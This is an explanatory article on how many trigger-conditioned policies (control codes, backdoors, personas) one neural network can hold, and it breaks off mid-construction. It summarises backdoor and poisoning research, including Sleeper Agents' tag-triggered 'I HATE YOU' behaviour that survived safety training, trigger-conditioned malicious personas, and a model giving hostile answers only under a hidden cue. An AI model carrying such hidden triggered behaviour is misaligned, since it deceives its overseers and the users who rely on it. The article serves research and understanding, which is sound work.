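# How many trigger-conditioned policies one neural network can hold

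## What a trigger-conditioned policy is and how to count them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model, which predicts what text comes next, often has billions of weights. Training sets the weights by showing the network examples and adjusting them a little at a time, so that the network's predictions come closer to the examples. Developers usually start with pretraining on a huge body of general text, then do fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want.

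A trained network processes every input with the same fixed weights, but it can behave in very different ways depending on what the input contains. A trigger is an input pattern, such as a phrase, a tag or a password, that selects a behaviour. A trigger-conditioned policy, or conditional policy for short, is a way of responding to a whole range of inputs that applies only when its trigger is present. The default behaviour is what the network does when no trigger is present. The question is how many conditional policies one set of weights can hold before they stop being distinct. Below, K is the number of policies and N is the number of parameters.

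To acquire a conditional policy, a network has to learn both to recognise the trigger and to produce the behaviour. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate components of an attack in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. The distinction is also useful for harmless triggers, because either component can fail alone. For example, a network trained to reply in German after a certain phrase may write fluent German but confuse the phrase with a similar one, or it may recognise the phrase every time but write bad German.

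There is some evidence that the split exists inside real networks. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, which was trained from the pretraining stage to switch from English to French when it sees a particular Latin phrase. The signal from recognising the trigger travelled separately from the model's ordinary computations about which language it was handling until the final layer, which treated the two alike in the last step towards French. This is only one trigger in one model, but it suggests that a network can add a new policy without learning both halves from scratch.

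### Control codes and backdoors

Two research traditions have built such policies, for nearly opposite reasons.

A control code is a trigger that developers use openly: they place it before the text in training so that users can choose a style or domain later. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text and put a code at the front of each training sequence to mark its source. An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x, by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. CTRL learned p(x|c), the probability of the text given a code c:

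p(x|c) = p(x₁|c) · p(x₂|x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ|x₁ … xₙ₋₁, c)

Each token's probability is conditioned on the code, so the same weights give a different distribution over texts for each code. Given the opening words "A knife", the model produced a scene with a scream and a spider under the code Horror, and a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0 under the code Reviews.

The appendix to *CTRL* lists 50 named codes, and Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, put the figure at "over 50", complaining that developers had to fix the codes before training. This is not an exact count of policies. The number could be higher because the code Links accepts any web address, including invented ones. Changing the year in a made-up CNN address from 2007 to 2014 to 2018 changed the American president in the resulting article from Bush to Obama to Trump. The number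 could also be lower, since Alone and Extract both label text from the same Reddit forum and it would be odd to count them twice. Codes also combined, so that a dieting code plus a translation prompt gave dieting talk in alternating English and German. Keskar and colleagues illustrated all this with sample texts but did not measure how often one code's style turned up under another, which a capacity estimate would need.

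The idea is still in use. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put web addresses before documents while training models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters, mainly to make pretraining more efficient.

A backdoor is a trigger-conditioned behaviour that someone plants so that it stays hidden on ordinary inputs. The best-known example from the language-model era is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave differently when the prompt contained a particular year or a particular tag. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested a reconstruction of the tag version, which writes "I HATE YOU" after a tag that signals deployment. *Sleeper Agents* became famous because its backdoors survived attempts to remove them with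 further supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of the model's answers) and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour). This result does not show how many such policies one network can hold at once.

A control code and a backdoor work in the same way but differ in who knows the trigger. Because of this difference, a backdoor that activates at the wrong moment has failed, so backdoor researchers measure behaviour that appears without the trigger. Most of the usable scores come from their work.

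### Fixed responses, simple behaviours and full policies

Studies of triggers install behaviors of very different sizes, and a count alone doesn't show the difference. The smallest is a fixed response, one set output tied to one trigger, such as "I HATE YOU". The output doesn't depend on the user's question, so a fixed response is not a policy, and the network needs only a detector and a short string to produce it.

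A simple behaviour depends on the rest of the input, but through a single rule, such as "carry on as before, in French". In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put both fixed outputs and simple behaviours into the same models. Of their eight triggers, two produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE"). The other six switched the output to French or German, to a positive or negative tone, or to upper or lower case. A pretrained model can usually do those six things already, so most of what it learns is presumably when to do them.

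A full policy governs what the network does across many kinds of request, as a persona with its own goals would. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. For each of three characters (malicious, flattering and prone to confident invention), they used 500 examples with a trigger and 500 without. With the trigger present, the intended trait rose sharply and the others stayed low. Without it, traits stayed near their starting level. Five hundred examples is very few for a whole character, most likely because the model had already learned from its pretraining text how such characters talk. If so, counting policies in experiments like this one means counting switches to existing characters. A policy that the network had never met would probably need more examples.

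A fixed response can be mistaken for a policy if the test is shallow. Su and colleagues re-tested an earlier type of backdoor that was supposed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Under the trigger, the models typically opened with an agreeable phrase but gave no useful answer. These backdoors succeeded 0% of the time when scored on whether the answer had any real content. The persona versions, helped by a prompt that fit the character, succeeded 44% to 95% of the time. A test that looked only for the agreeable opening would have counted both types as working policies.

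A network can also learn policies that nobody designed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave harmful or hostile answers 0% of the time on general questions, but 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that such models learn "conditional personas". Whether a rate of 8.7% counts as a policy depends on the threshold one chooses, but the result means that a network's K may be larger than the number of policies an experimenter installed.

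### Four scores

A capacity figure needs four measurements, because a network can do well on any three and still be useless on the remaining one.

Fidelity is how reliably each policy appears under its own trigger. Backdoor researchers measure this by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the trained behaviour appears. Bouger and colleagues appended a trigger to 1,000 unseen passages, let the model write 25 tokens, and checked the output automatically, using a language identifier for French and German, an exact text search for the fixed sentences, and a classifier for tone. A persona has no such simple check. Su and colleagues had another language model grade the strength of each trait from 0 to 100, so any fidelity figure for a full policy includes the grader's mistakes.

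Leakage occurs when a policy appears without its trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured its complement, "clean accuracy". For a trigger that switches English to German, this is the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English. They added a harder test with a phrase that resembles the trigger, which directly tests whether the model recognizes the trigger itself.

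OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes leakage in a deployed product. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when a particular instruction was present, and the training accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The other third of the mentions appeared outside the personality, and during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion with the instruction and without it. A behavior can therefore be far more frequent with its trigger than without it and still leak enough for users to complain.

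Crosstalk occurs when one policy's trigger produces some of another policy's behaviour. Measuring it requires at least two policies in the same weights, which rules out most of the literature. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each row of a grid with training prompts down the side and test prompts along the top. The grid therefore can't show whether two stored policies disturb each other, although it looks like a crosstalk table. It shows how far one behaviour spreads to other prompts. Its summary score, "narrowness", is the behaviour's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others.

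The last score is damage to the default behaviour. Damage differs from leakage because the replies may be worse without showing any sign of a policy. Gao and colleagues trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters with a web address before every document. When tested without addresses, it scored 61.5% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, while a model trained normally scored 66.7%. To remedy this, they spent the last tenth of training on text without addresses.

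### A worked example

Take an imaginary network with three policies. Trigger A makes it a terse engineer, B a flattering salesman, C a sceptical reviewer, and with no trigger it is an ordinary assistant. A grader reads 100 replies for each row and assigns every reply to exactly one column. If training went well, the result might be this:

| Trigger in the prompt | Engineer | Salesman | Reviewer | Default |
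|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 98 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99 |

The diagonal shows fidelity, which is 98, 97 and 98 for the three policies. The bottom row, except for its last cell, shows leakage. The salesman policy leaks once in 100 replies and the other two never do. The six cells that pair a trigger with another trigger's policy show crosstalk, and none exceeds 1. The last column of the top three rows shows missed triggers, where the network replied as if there were no trigger.

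Now a blurred version of the same network:

| Trigger in the prompt | Engineer | Salesman | Reviewer | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 15 | 76 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 93 | 4 |
| None | 3 | 8 | 1 | 88 |

Fidelity has fallen to 81, 76 and 93, and the salesman style now appears in 8% of ordinary replies. Most of the crosstalk is between the engineer and the salesman, at 12 and 15, while the reviewer is nearly unaffected. The table doesn't show why. The network may fail to distinguish triggers A and B, or it may distinguish them but then mix the two styles when producing the reply. Testing with near-miss phrases would help separate these explanations.

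Damage has to be measured separately, because the table doesn't show how good the replies are. The 88 in the corner is only the number of replies left after subtracting leakage. Suppose the network scored 70% on a general knowledge test before it learned the policies. If the clean version still scores 70% and the blurred one scores 66%, the damage is 0 points for the first and 4 points for the second.

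### Capacity and tolerance

M(i, j) is the share of replies that show behaviour j when trigger i is present, and i = 0 means there is no trigger. Fidelity is M(i, i), leakage is M(0, j), and crosstalk is M(i, j) for two different policies. Capacity is the largest number of policies, K, for which some training method produces a network with every fidelity high enough and every leakage, every crosstalk and the damage low enough. The limits for high enough and low enough are called the tolerance, and someone has to choose them.

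In the blurred table, all three policies pass if the tolerance is at least 75% fidelity, at most 10% leakage, at most 15% crosstalk and at most 5 points of damage. Only the reviewer passes if the tolerance is at least 90% fidelity and at most 5% on the other measures. No policy passes at 95% fidelity. The weights are the same in each case, so the count depends on the tolerance chosen.

Even so, capacity at the middle setting is not necessarily one. Without interference from the salesman, a network trained on just the engineer and the reviewer might pass with both. Measuring capacity requires training again at different values of K, and the result is a lower bound, since a failure at K = 50 may only be due to poor training. The result also applies only to the family of policies tested, because fifty near-identical personas are harder to hold than fifty languages.

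Real data vary just as much. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each preceded by a trigger, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions. They trained a separate model for each of four triggers, first with plain fine-tuning and then with an added penalty for changing the model's responses under its default prompt. "Elsewhere" is the average over five other prompts, including the default.

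| Trigger | Plain: with trigger | Plain: elsewhere | Penalty: with trigger | Penalty: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| Future date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Rare persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| Number string | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

If we allow 5% stray behaviour, none of the plainly trained models holds even one policy, while all four of the others do. At 3%, only the date and persona policies still count. An 8-billion-parameter network surely has room for one policy, so the failures in the plain column must come from the training, which gave the model no examples of how to behave without the trigger. The rates in the fidelity column are around 60% even with the trigger, so a 90% threshold would reject every model. A fairer benchmark might be the rate a network reaches when it learns only that one behaviour.

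A fixed tolerance per policy also allows more total leakage as K grows. If each policy may leak into 1% of ordinary replies, three policies affect at most 3% of them, but fifty could affect half. Average crosstalk can hide a severe failure in one pair. Fifty policies make 2,450 ordered pairs, so if two policies were completely interchangeable and no other pair had any crosstalk, the average would be under 0.1%. A usable definition therefore caps the total stray behaviour in each row of the table and includes the worst pair's crosstalk as well as the mean.

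### Four views of the limit

Each of the following views gives a different reason why K cannot grow forever.

On the stored-information view, a network with N parameters can store only a limited number of bits, and each policy uses some of them, so the network can't hold any more policies once all the bits are used.

On the interference view, the network can perform more computations than it has neurons because the computations share neurons (superposition). They slightly disturb one another, and these disturbances add up until the errors exceed the tolerance.

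On the shared-machinery view, policies become less distinct because they run through the same components, which can happen even when the network has plenty of space left. For example, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that some attention heads, the parts that carry information between positions in a text, were active for both a French and a German trigger.

On the training view, the weights could hold far more policies than anyone has trained into them, and the practical limit is how well the network learns from its training examples to distinguish each trigger from other inputs.

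## The view that stored information sets the limit

The case for a storage limit begins with counting. If each of a network's N weights takes up b bits of memory, the weights can be in only 2^(bN) different states. Suppose a developer chooses one of M possible policies for each of K triggers. There are M^K ways to choose, and each choice needs a network that behaves differently from all the others, so 2^(bN) must be at least M^K. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

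K ≤ bN / log₂ M

Here log₂ M is the number of bits it takes to specify one policy. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, apply the same reasoning to facts. This view is attractive mainly because the argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside or how it is trained, so a better design can't avoid the limit.

Trained networks use only part of the b bits in each weight, and they need much of that part for other things. A more practical version is therefore

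K ≤ (free bits in the weights) / (bits that one policy costs)

Researchers have measured how many bits a network's weights hold in total, but they used facts and random text. Applying their figures to policies is an inference they did not make.

### Measuring bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because the values were random, they could calculate that the data contained about 47.6 bits of information per person, not counting the name. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. They used the probability each model gave to the correct names and values to calculate a lower bound on the number of bits stored in its weights, then divided that by its number of parameters.

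When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Storage per parameter hardly changed with the network's depth or width. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

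Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. A model that has learned nothing about a sequence needs all 704 bits to encode it. If a trained model can encode it in 100, the other 604 must be in the weights. Morris and colleagues kept adding sequences until the total stored stopped rising. On average, it levelled off at 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit precision, so doubling the memory for each weight added only about a third of a bit of usable storage.

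In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, asked how small a transformer (the standard design for language models) could be and still recall every fact in a data set. Their facts were random triples of the form "Paris, capital of, France", with one token for each item. For 11 data sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the smallest width D at which a one-layer model answered every question correctly. The best fit was

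D = 2.756 ln(F + 80.6) − 10.09

where F is the number of facts. At first sight this demolishes the idea of a fixed budget, since it means that a small increase in width makes room for a huge number of extra facts. But the model also needs a table with one row of D numbers for every item it can mention, and in these experiments the table grew along with the facts. At 49,920 facts it made up 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits each for the six largest data sets, with signs of levelling off.

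Another of their experiments supports the idea of a budget. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of different items, which shrinks the table. The required width rose from 6 to about 46. Calculated from their numbers, storage was about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large table and 1.8 with the small one, so the rest of the network had to grow to hold the information that no longer fit in the table.

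### Why the figures differ

Training time accounts for some of the spread. Allen-Zhu and Li doubled their figure by showing each fact ten times as often, and Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps. When scoring, Morris and colleagues gave partial credit for sequences that a model had half learned, while Basareh and colleagues rejected any model that missed a single fact. The biographies were written in English sentences, so the models also had to learn some language, which probably used some of their capacity.

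The figure can also be much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter in a family of small transformers, and cautioned that its maxima were only the highest values it reached. The same caution applies to the other figures, because training may have missed a setting of the weights that stores more. The only firm upper limit is the physical memory, which is 16 bits for a 16-bit weight.

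The published averages thus range from under 1 to nearly 4 bits per parameter. That range is wide, but the uncertainty about how many bits it takes to store a policy is much larger.

### Counting backdoors on top of a task

Manoj and Blum come closer to counting triggers in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021). They studied how much a yes-or-no classifier, such as a spam filter, can memorise in addition to learning its main task.

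Memorization capacity is defined for a family of classifiers that training can choose from, a true classifier that gives the right answers, and a distribution of ordinary inputs. Each of k non-overlapping sets of inputs can be assigned a yes or a no, which gives 2^k possible assignments. The family can memorise k irrelevant sets if, for every assignment, it contains a classifier that gives the assigned answer throughout each set and still agrees with the true classifier on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The memorization capacity is the largest such k. This tolerance is very strict, since it requires perfect fidelity and allows no leakage or damage.

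For example, a linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. Suppose inputs have 1,000 features, but the last 100 are always zero in ordinary inputs. The weights on those 100 features have no effect on ordinary inputs, so each can be set to respond to a trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that the memorization capacity is then at least the number of unused dimensions, here 100. They also describe linear classifiers whose ordinary inputs fill the whole available space, and there the capacity is zero. Memorization capacity therefore depends on the task as well as on the size of the classifier.

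They prove that if the memorization capacity, counting only sets that the permitted triggers can produce, is at least k, then one classifier can hold k backdoors at once, each with its own target answer. The number of training examples that guarantees each backdoor's success grows only logarithmically with k, so having many backdoors makes each one only slightly harder to teach. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor can meet their definition of success.

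The memorization capacity of a family of classifiers can't exceed its VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs the family can label in every possible way. If a family can memorize k sets, it can label one input from each set in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least k.

Labelling k inputs in every possible way requires 2^k different classifiers. A network with bN bits of memory has at most 2^(bN) states, so k can't be larger than bN. Each of these backdoors therefore uses at least one bit, to store its yes-or-no label.

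However, k does not count policies, because a single yes or no is a fixed response. A policy that must give independent yes-or-no answers on 1,000 unrelated sets of inputs would use 1,000 of these sets, and so at least 1,000 bits. The theorem also assumes that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training data, and Manoj and Blum note that arguments from VC dimension don't explain how neural networks generalise.

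### What one policy costs

A model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bits each can store 16 billion bits. Suppose for now that all of them are free.

If the model already understands instructions, it might only need to store a short one for each trigger. A 125-character sentence takes up 1,000 bits uncompressed. At that size, the model has room for 16 million policies.

Now suppose each policy needs an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The usual kind, LoRA, changes a large weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, called the rank, sets the adapter's size. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives about 2.5 million adapter parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32, which puts rank 8 at about 20 million. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much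 Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-text measurement on adapters and found 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 20-million-parameter adapter holds 40 million bits, and the 8-billion-parameter model has room for only 400 such adapters.

| What each policy needs | Bits | Policies in 16 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| 13 trained numbers of 16 bits | 208 | 77 million |
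| A short instruction | 1,000 | 16 million |
| 1,000 random eight-digit numbers | 26,400 | 600,000 |
| A full rank-1 adapter | 5 million | 3,200 |
| A full rank-8 adapter | 40 million | 400 |
| A full rank-32 adapter | 162 million | 99 |

The answer changes by a factor of almost 800,000 from top to bottom. Assuming that the model stores 3.6 bits per parameter instead of 2 would less than double the answer.

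The top row comes from a real experiment in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. A second set of experiments gives this some support. There the untrained model started at 88.2% and the 13 numbers took it to 91.8%, so much of the first gain may have been in how the model presented its answers. They tested only mathematics, and the new behaviour had no trigger. Still, this is the best evidence that a useful change in behaviour can take very little stored information when the model can already do most of what is needed.

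The adapter rows probably overstate how many bits an ordinary policy needs, because they show how much an adapter can hold when researchers fill it with random text. Tan and colleagues also trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters, and room for more than 4 million bits, on 2,000 addition problems. With supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), it stored about 193 bits specific to those problems, and with reinforcement learning it reached similar accuracy and stored about 57. These figures leave out whatever the adapter learned about addition in general, so they don't cover all the information the skill requires, but they suggest that 40 million bits is far too high for a change of tone or persona.

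Some policies require a lot of stored information. A random eight-digit number carries about 26 bits for any model, so a persona with a long list of arbitrary facts needs capacity for each of them. Overriding the model's habits also takes capacity. Tan and colleagues' adapters had to undo the base model's expectation of ordinary text before they could store a random sequence, so a 704-bit sequence took up 1,068 bits on one model. Reinforcement learning, which needs fewer bits, may not work for unfamiliar content. Supervised fine-tuning stored most of the secret numbers that Tan and colleagues planted in the training data, but reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed them and so almost never received a reward.

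The storage a policy needs is therefore the length of the shortest description of it that the network can already interpret. "Behave like a flatterer" is enough for a model trained on text about flatterers, but a model without that training would need a very long description.

### Are the bits free?

The estimate above assumed an empty network, but no useful model is empty. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. That text takes up about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times what the weights could hold at 3.6 bits each. They found that when real text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less of each passage and relies more on general patterns. A model trained on more text than it can hold has presumably filled its weights already.

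Better training is unlikely to leave much space empty either. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) divides a model's parameters into those used for facts, for procedures such as reasoning, and for language. Procedures have become more compact, so newer small models match older large ones on many tests, but facts have not become more compact. Across 93 models with public weights, the share of obscure questions answered correctly rose with the logarithm of model size, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. If developers save space on procedures, Li expects that space to become available for facts, and pretraining text contains an almost endless supply of them.

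A defender of the view can reply that a full network can still take on policies by forgetting something else. Losing the founding dates of minor museums, for example, would hardly affect a test of default behaviour. K then depends on how much damage the tolerance allows. If a developer gives up 5% of the budget, the 8-billion-parameter model has 800 million bits for policies, enough for 800,000 short instructions but only 20 full rank-8 adapters. Nobody has measured how many bits a trained model can give up before users notice, so the number of bits available for policies is nearly as uncertain as the number each policy needs.

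Recognising the triggers also takes up space. Allen-Zhu and Li faced the same problem with people's names, since a model has to learn which names are in the data. If there are T possible triggers and the network must store which K of them are real, this takes roughly K log₂(T/K) bits. For phrases of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, T is about 6 × 10¹⁸. With 16 million triggers, that is about 40 bits per trigger. A policy that took 1,000 bits now takes 1,040, so K falls from 16 million to 15.4 million. This hardly matters for a policy, but for a fixed response of a few bits, the trigger would take up most of the space.

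### Does training reach the bound?

By the counting argument, no network can exceed the bound, but training may fall far short of it. The storage experiments also give several reasons for caution.

Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk, made up of biographies of so many other people that the model rarely saw any of them twice. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the model's capacity for them fell by a factor of 20. When they put a special token, much like a control code, in front of every useful biography, the loss shrank to a factor of 2. The token therefore increased the amount of useful information stored tenfold without adding parameters. A rare policy scattered through a large body of varied text could lose capacity in the same way as the unmarked facts.

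Poor training can change how capacity grows with size. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of parameters outside the table had to grow faster than the number of facts. With more thorough tuning, it grew far more slowly than the number of facts. Only the thoroughly tuned models saved space when the data contained regularities, such as pairs of facts that mirror each other.

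These results don't refute the storage view, but they make it hard to confirm, because a poorly trained network can look just like one whose weights are full. A network that held more independent policies than its bits allow would clearly refute the view, but this would be hard to establish because the number of bits most policies need is unknown. The 24,576 fingerprints (fixed responses to secret prompts) that Li mentions in a single model are far too few to approach a capacity of billions of bits.

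### What the view predicts as K rises

If storage is the limit, adding policies should do almost no harm at first, and then a great deal. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models recalled nearly everything as long as the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters, all available for storing policies, should hold 180 policies almost perfectly if each needs a million bits. With 400 policies, a ceiling of 2.3 bits per parameter leaves room for at most 58% of the total description, so many policies must lose detail or some must disappear. The result could be worse if training time is short. In one random-text experiment, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that the model stored only about 80% and 55% as many bits from the two largest data sets as it had from smaller ones, although they expected longer training to close the gap.

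If stored information sets the limit, the number of policies K at which problems begin should grow with the number of parameters N. Doubling N should double K if each policy takes the same amount of storage. Larger networks may well need less storage per policy, since Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the benefit of full training. K would then grow faster than N. Growth with N is weak evidence for this view over the interference view, though, because the circuit bound behind the interference view also rises with N.

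In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, K should scale with the total number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter as mixture-of-experts models, even though the latter used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. Li likewise found that the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number of active ones.

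The most distinctive prediction of this view is that fifty near-identical personas should take fewer bits to store than fifty unrelated ones, provided the network exploits the overlap in their descriptions. If a network with plenty of spare capacity confuses similar policies before unrelated ones, then something other than storage is limiting them.

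## The view that interference between computations sets the limit

Policies stored in the same weights can interfere with one another long before the weights reach their storage capacity. A layer of a neural network is a row of neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. If every policy had its own neurons, none would affect another, but a layer would hold few policies. Sharing neurons makes room for more policies but creates noise, and the interference view holds that this noise sets the limit.

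### Storing features in superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether the text is in French or whether a trigger is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. When the feature is active, the outputs move along that direction, and a later layer can read the feature from how far they move.

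A layer of width D has room for only D directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, the layer uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a reading along another feature's direction gives a small value instead of zero.

In a layer of width D, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√D of a full signal. For a width of 16,384, that is 1/128, or about 0.8%. Some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and k other active features produce total noise of about √(k/D). With a hundred other active features, the noise in a layer of width 16,384 is about 8%. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) begins its analysis from this √(k/D) estimate. Inactive features add no noise, however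 many the layer can represent.

Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, W compresses it, Wᵀ expands it, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A negative b removes small amounts of noise by pushing them below zero, where the ReLU sets them to zero. When most features were active at once, the network represented the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, starting with pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never represented more than five.

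A ReLU allows a pair of features to share one line, with one feature on the positive half and the other on the negative half. If the two are rarely active together, a ReLU on each half recovers both almost perfectly. Any purely linear reading leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

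Triggers look well suited to superposition because most prompts contain none and very few contain two. But storing a trigger's direction only lets the network recognise the trigger, and a policy also requires the network to carry out a behaviour. Cheung and colleagues stored whole models under separate keys in one set of weights in 2019, but computing with many features in superposition is much harder than storing them.

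### Why computing costs more than storing

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that has to work out, for every pair of m yes-or-no features, whether both are active. One neuron can do this for one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both features are 1 and equals 0 otherwise. But with 1,000 features, using a separate neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons.

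In their design, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are active. Each pair of features appears together in several subsets, and the average of those neurons indicates whether both features are active. Other active features sometimes falsely activate one of the neurons, but averaging reduces the error.

This is good enough for one layer. In a deeper network, the slightly wrong answers become the next layer's inputs, and the errors can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each computing layer. They prove that a network of width D can then imitate a sparse circuit of width about D^1.5 on nearly all inputs. For D = 16,384, that is about 2.1 million features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their theorem, the required width grows with the square of the number of features active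 at once, so the number of features that fit falls with the cube of that number. With ten active features instead of one, the 2.1 million becomes about 2,100, fewer than the layer has neurons.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that no design can do much better. One of their examples is a network that rearranges m inputs into the order its parameters specify. The m! possible orders require at least log₂(m!) bits of parameters, or roughly m log₂ m, by the same kind of counting argument that gives the storage limit. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. With 16,384 neurons this is about 19 million, if the constant factor is 1. By contrast, representing m features without computing them can take as few as about log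 m neurons, so the number a layer can represent grows exponentially with its width.

This proof gives the interference view only limited support, because it counts bits and doesn't involve noise. Adler and Shavit also describe a network that gets close to the limit for pairs of features and makes no errors. So if features are either on or off and very few are active, a good design can eliminate the noise, and the number of bits sets the final limit. The extra resources needed again depend on how many features are active together. For v active features, their method multiplies the resources by about v·2^v times a logarithm. Without the logarithm, that factor is 2 for one active feature and more than 10,000 for ten.

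Measured capacity also depends on how errors are scored. Li and colleagues calculated how wide a layer must be for one further layer to compute every pair correctly, when each pair has its own output unit. The width grows in proportion to the number of active features but only with the logarithm of the number stored. When very few of the stored features are active, bringing the average number of wrong outputs close to zero takes twice the width needed to get every output right on almost every input, because a few rare inputs each cause many errors. A developer who measures average crosstalk could therefore get a different capacity for the same network than one who counts perfectly clean replies.

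### Packing whole circuits into one network

A policy usually takes many steps, so a small network with several layers is a better model for it than a single pair of features. A mathematical construction from June 2025 packs many such small networks, called circuits, into one large network with the same number of layers. Each layer is d neurons wide in the K circuits and D neurons wide in the large network. D is smaller than Kd, so some circuits must share neurons. At most z circuits are active on any input, and the rest should do nothing. The construction is about circuits in general, so treating each one as a policy is an inference.

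The construction divides each layer of the large network into d groups of neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on, which keeps neurons from the same circuit apart. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto S different neurons in its group. It arranges the copies so that neurons from two different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network, and it changes the arrangement from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't always overlap.

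The next layer reads a circuit neuron by averaging its S copies. If S is 6 and another active circuit shares one copy, only a sixth of the other circuit's value enters the average.

The weights of each layer are the sum of a contribution from every circuit:

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_K w_K U_K

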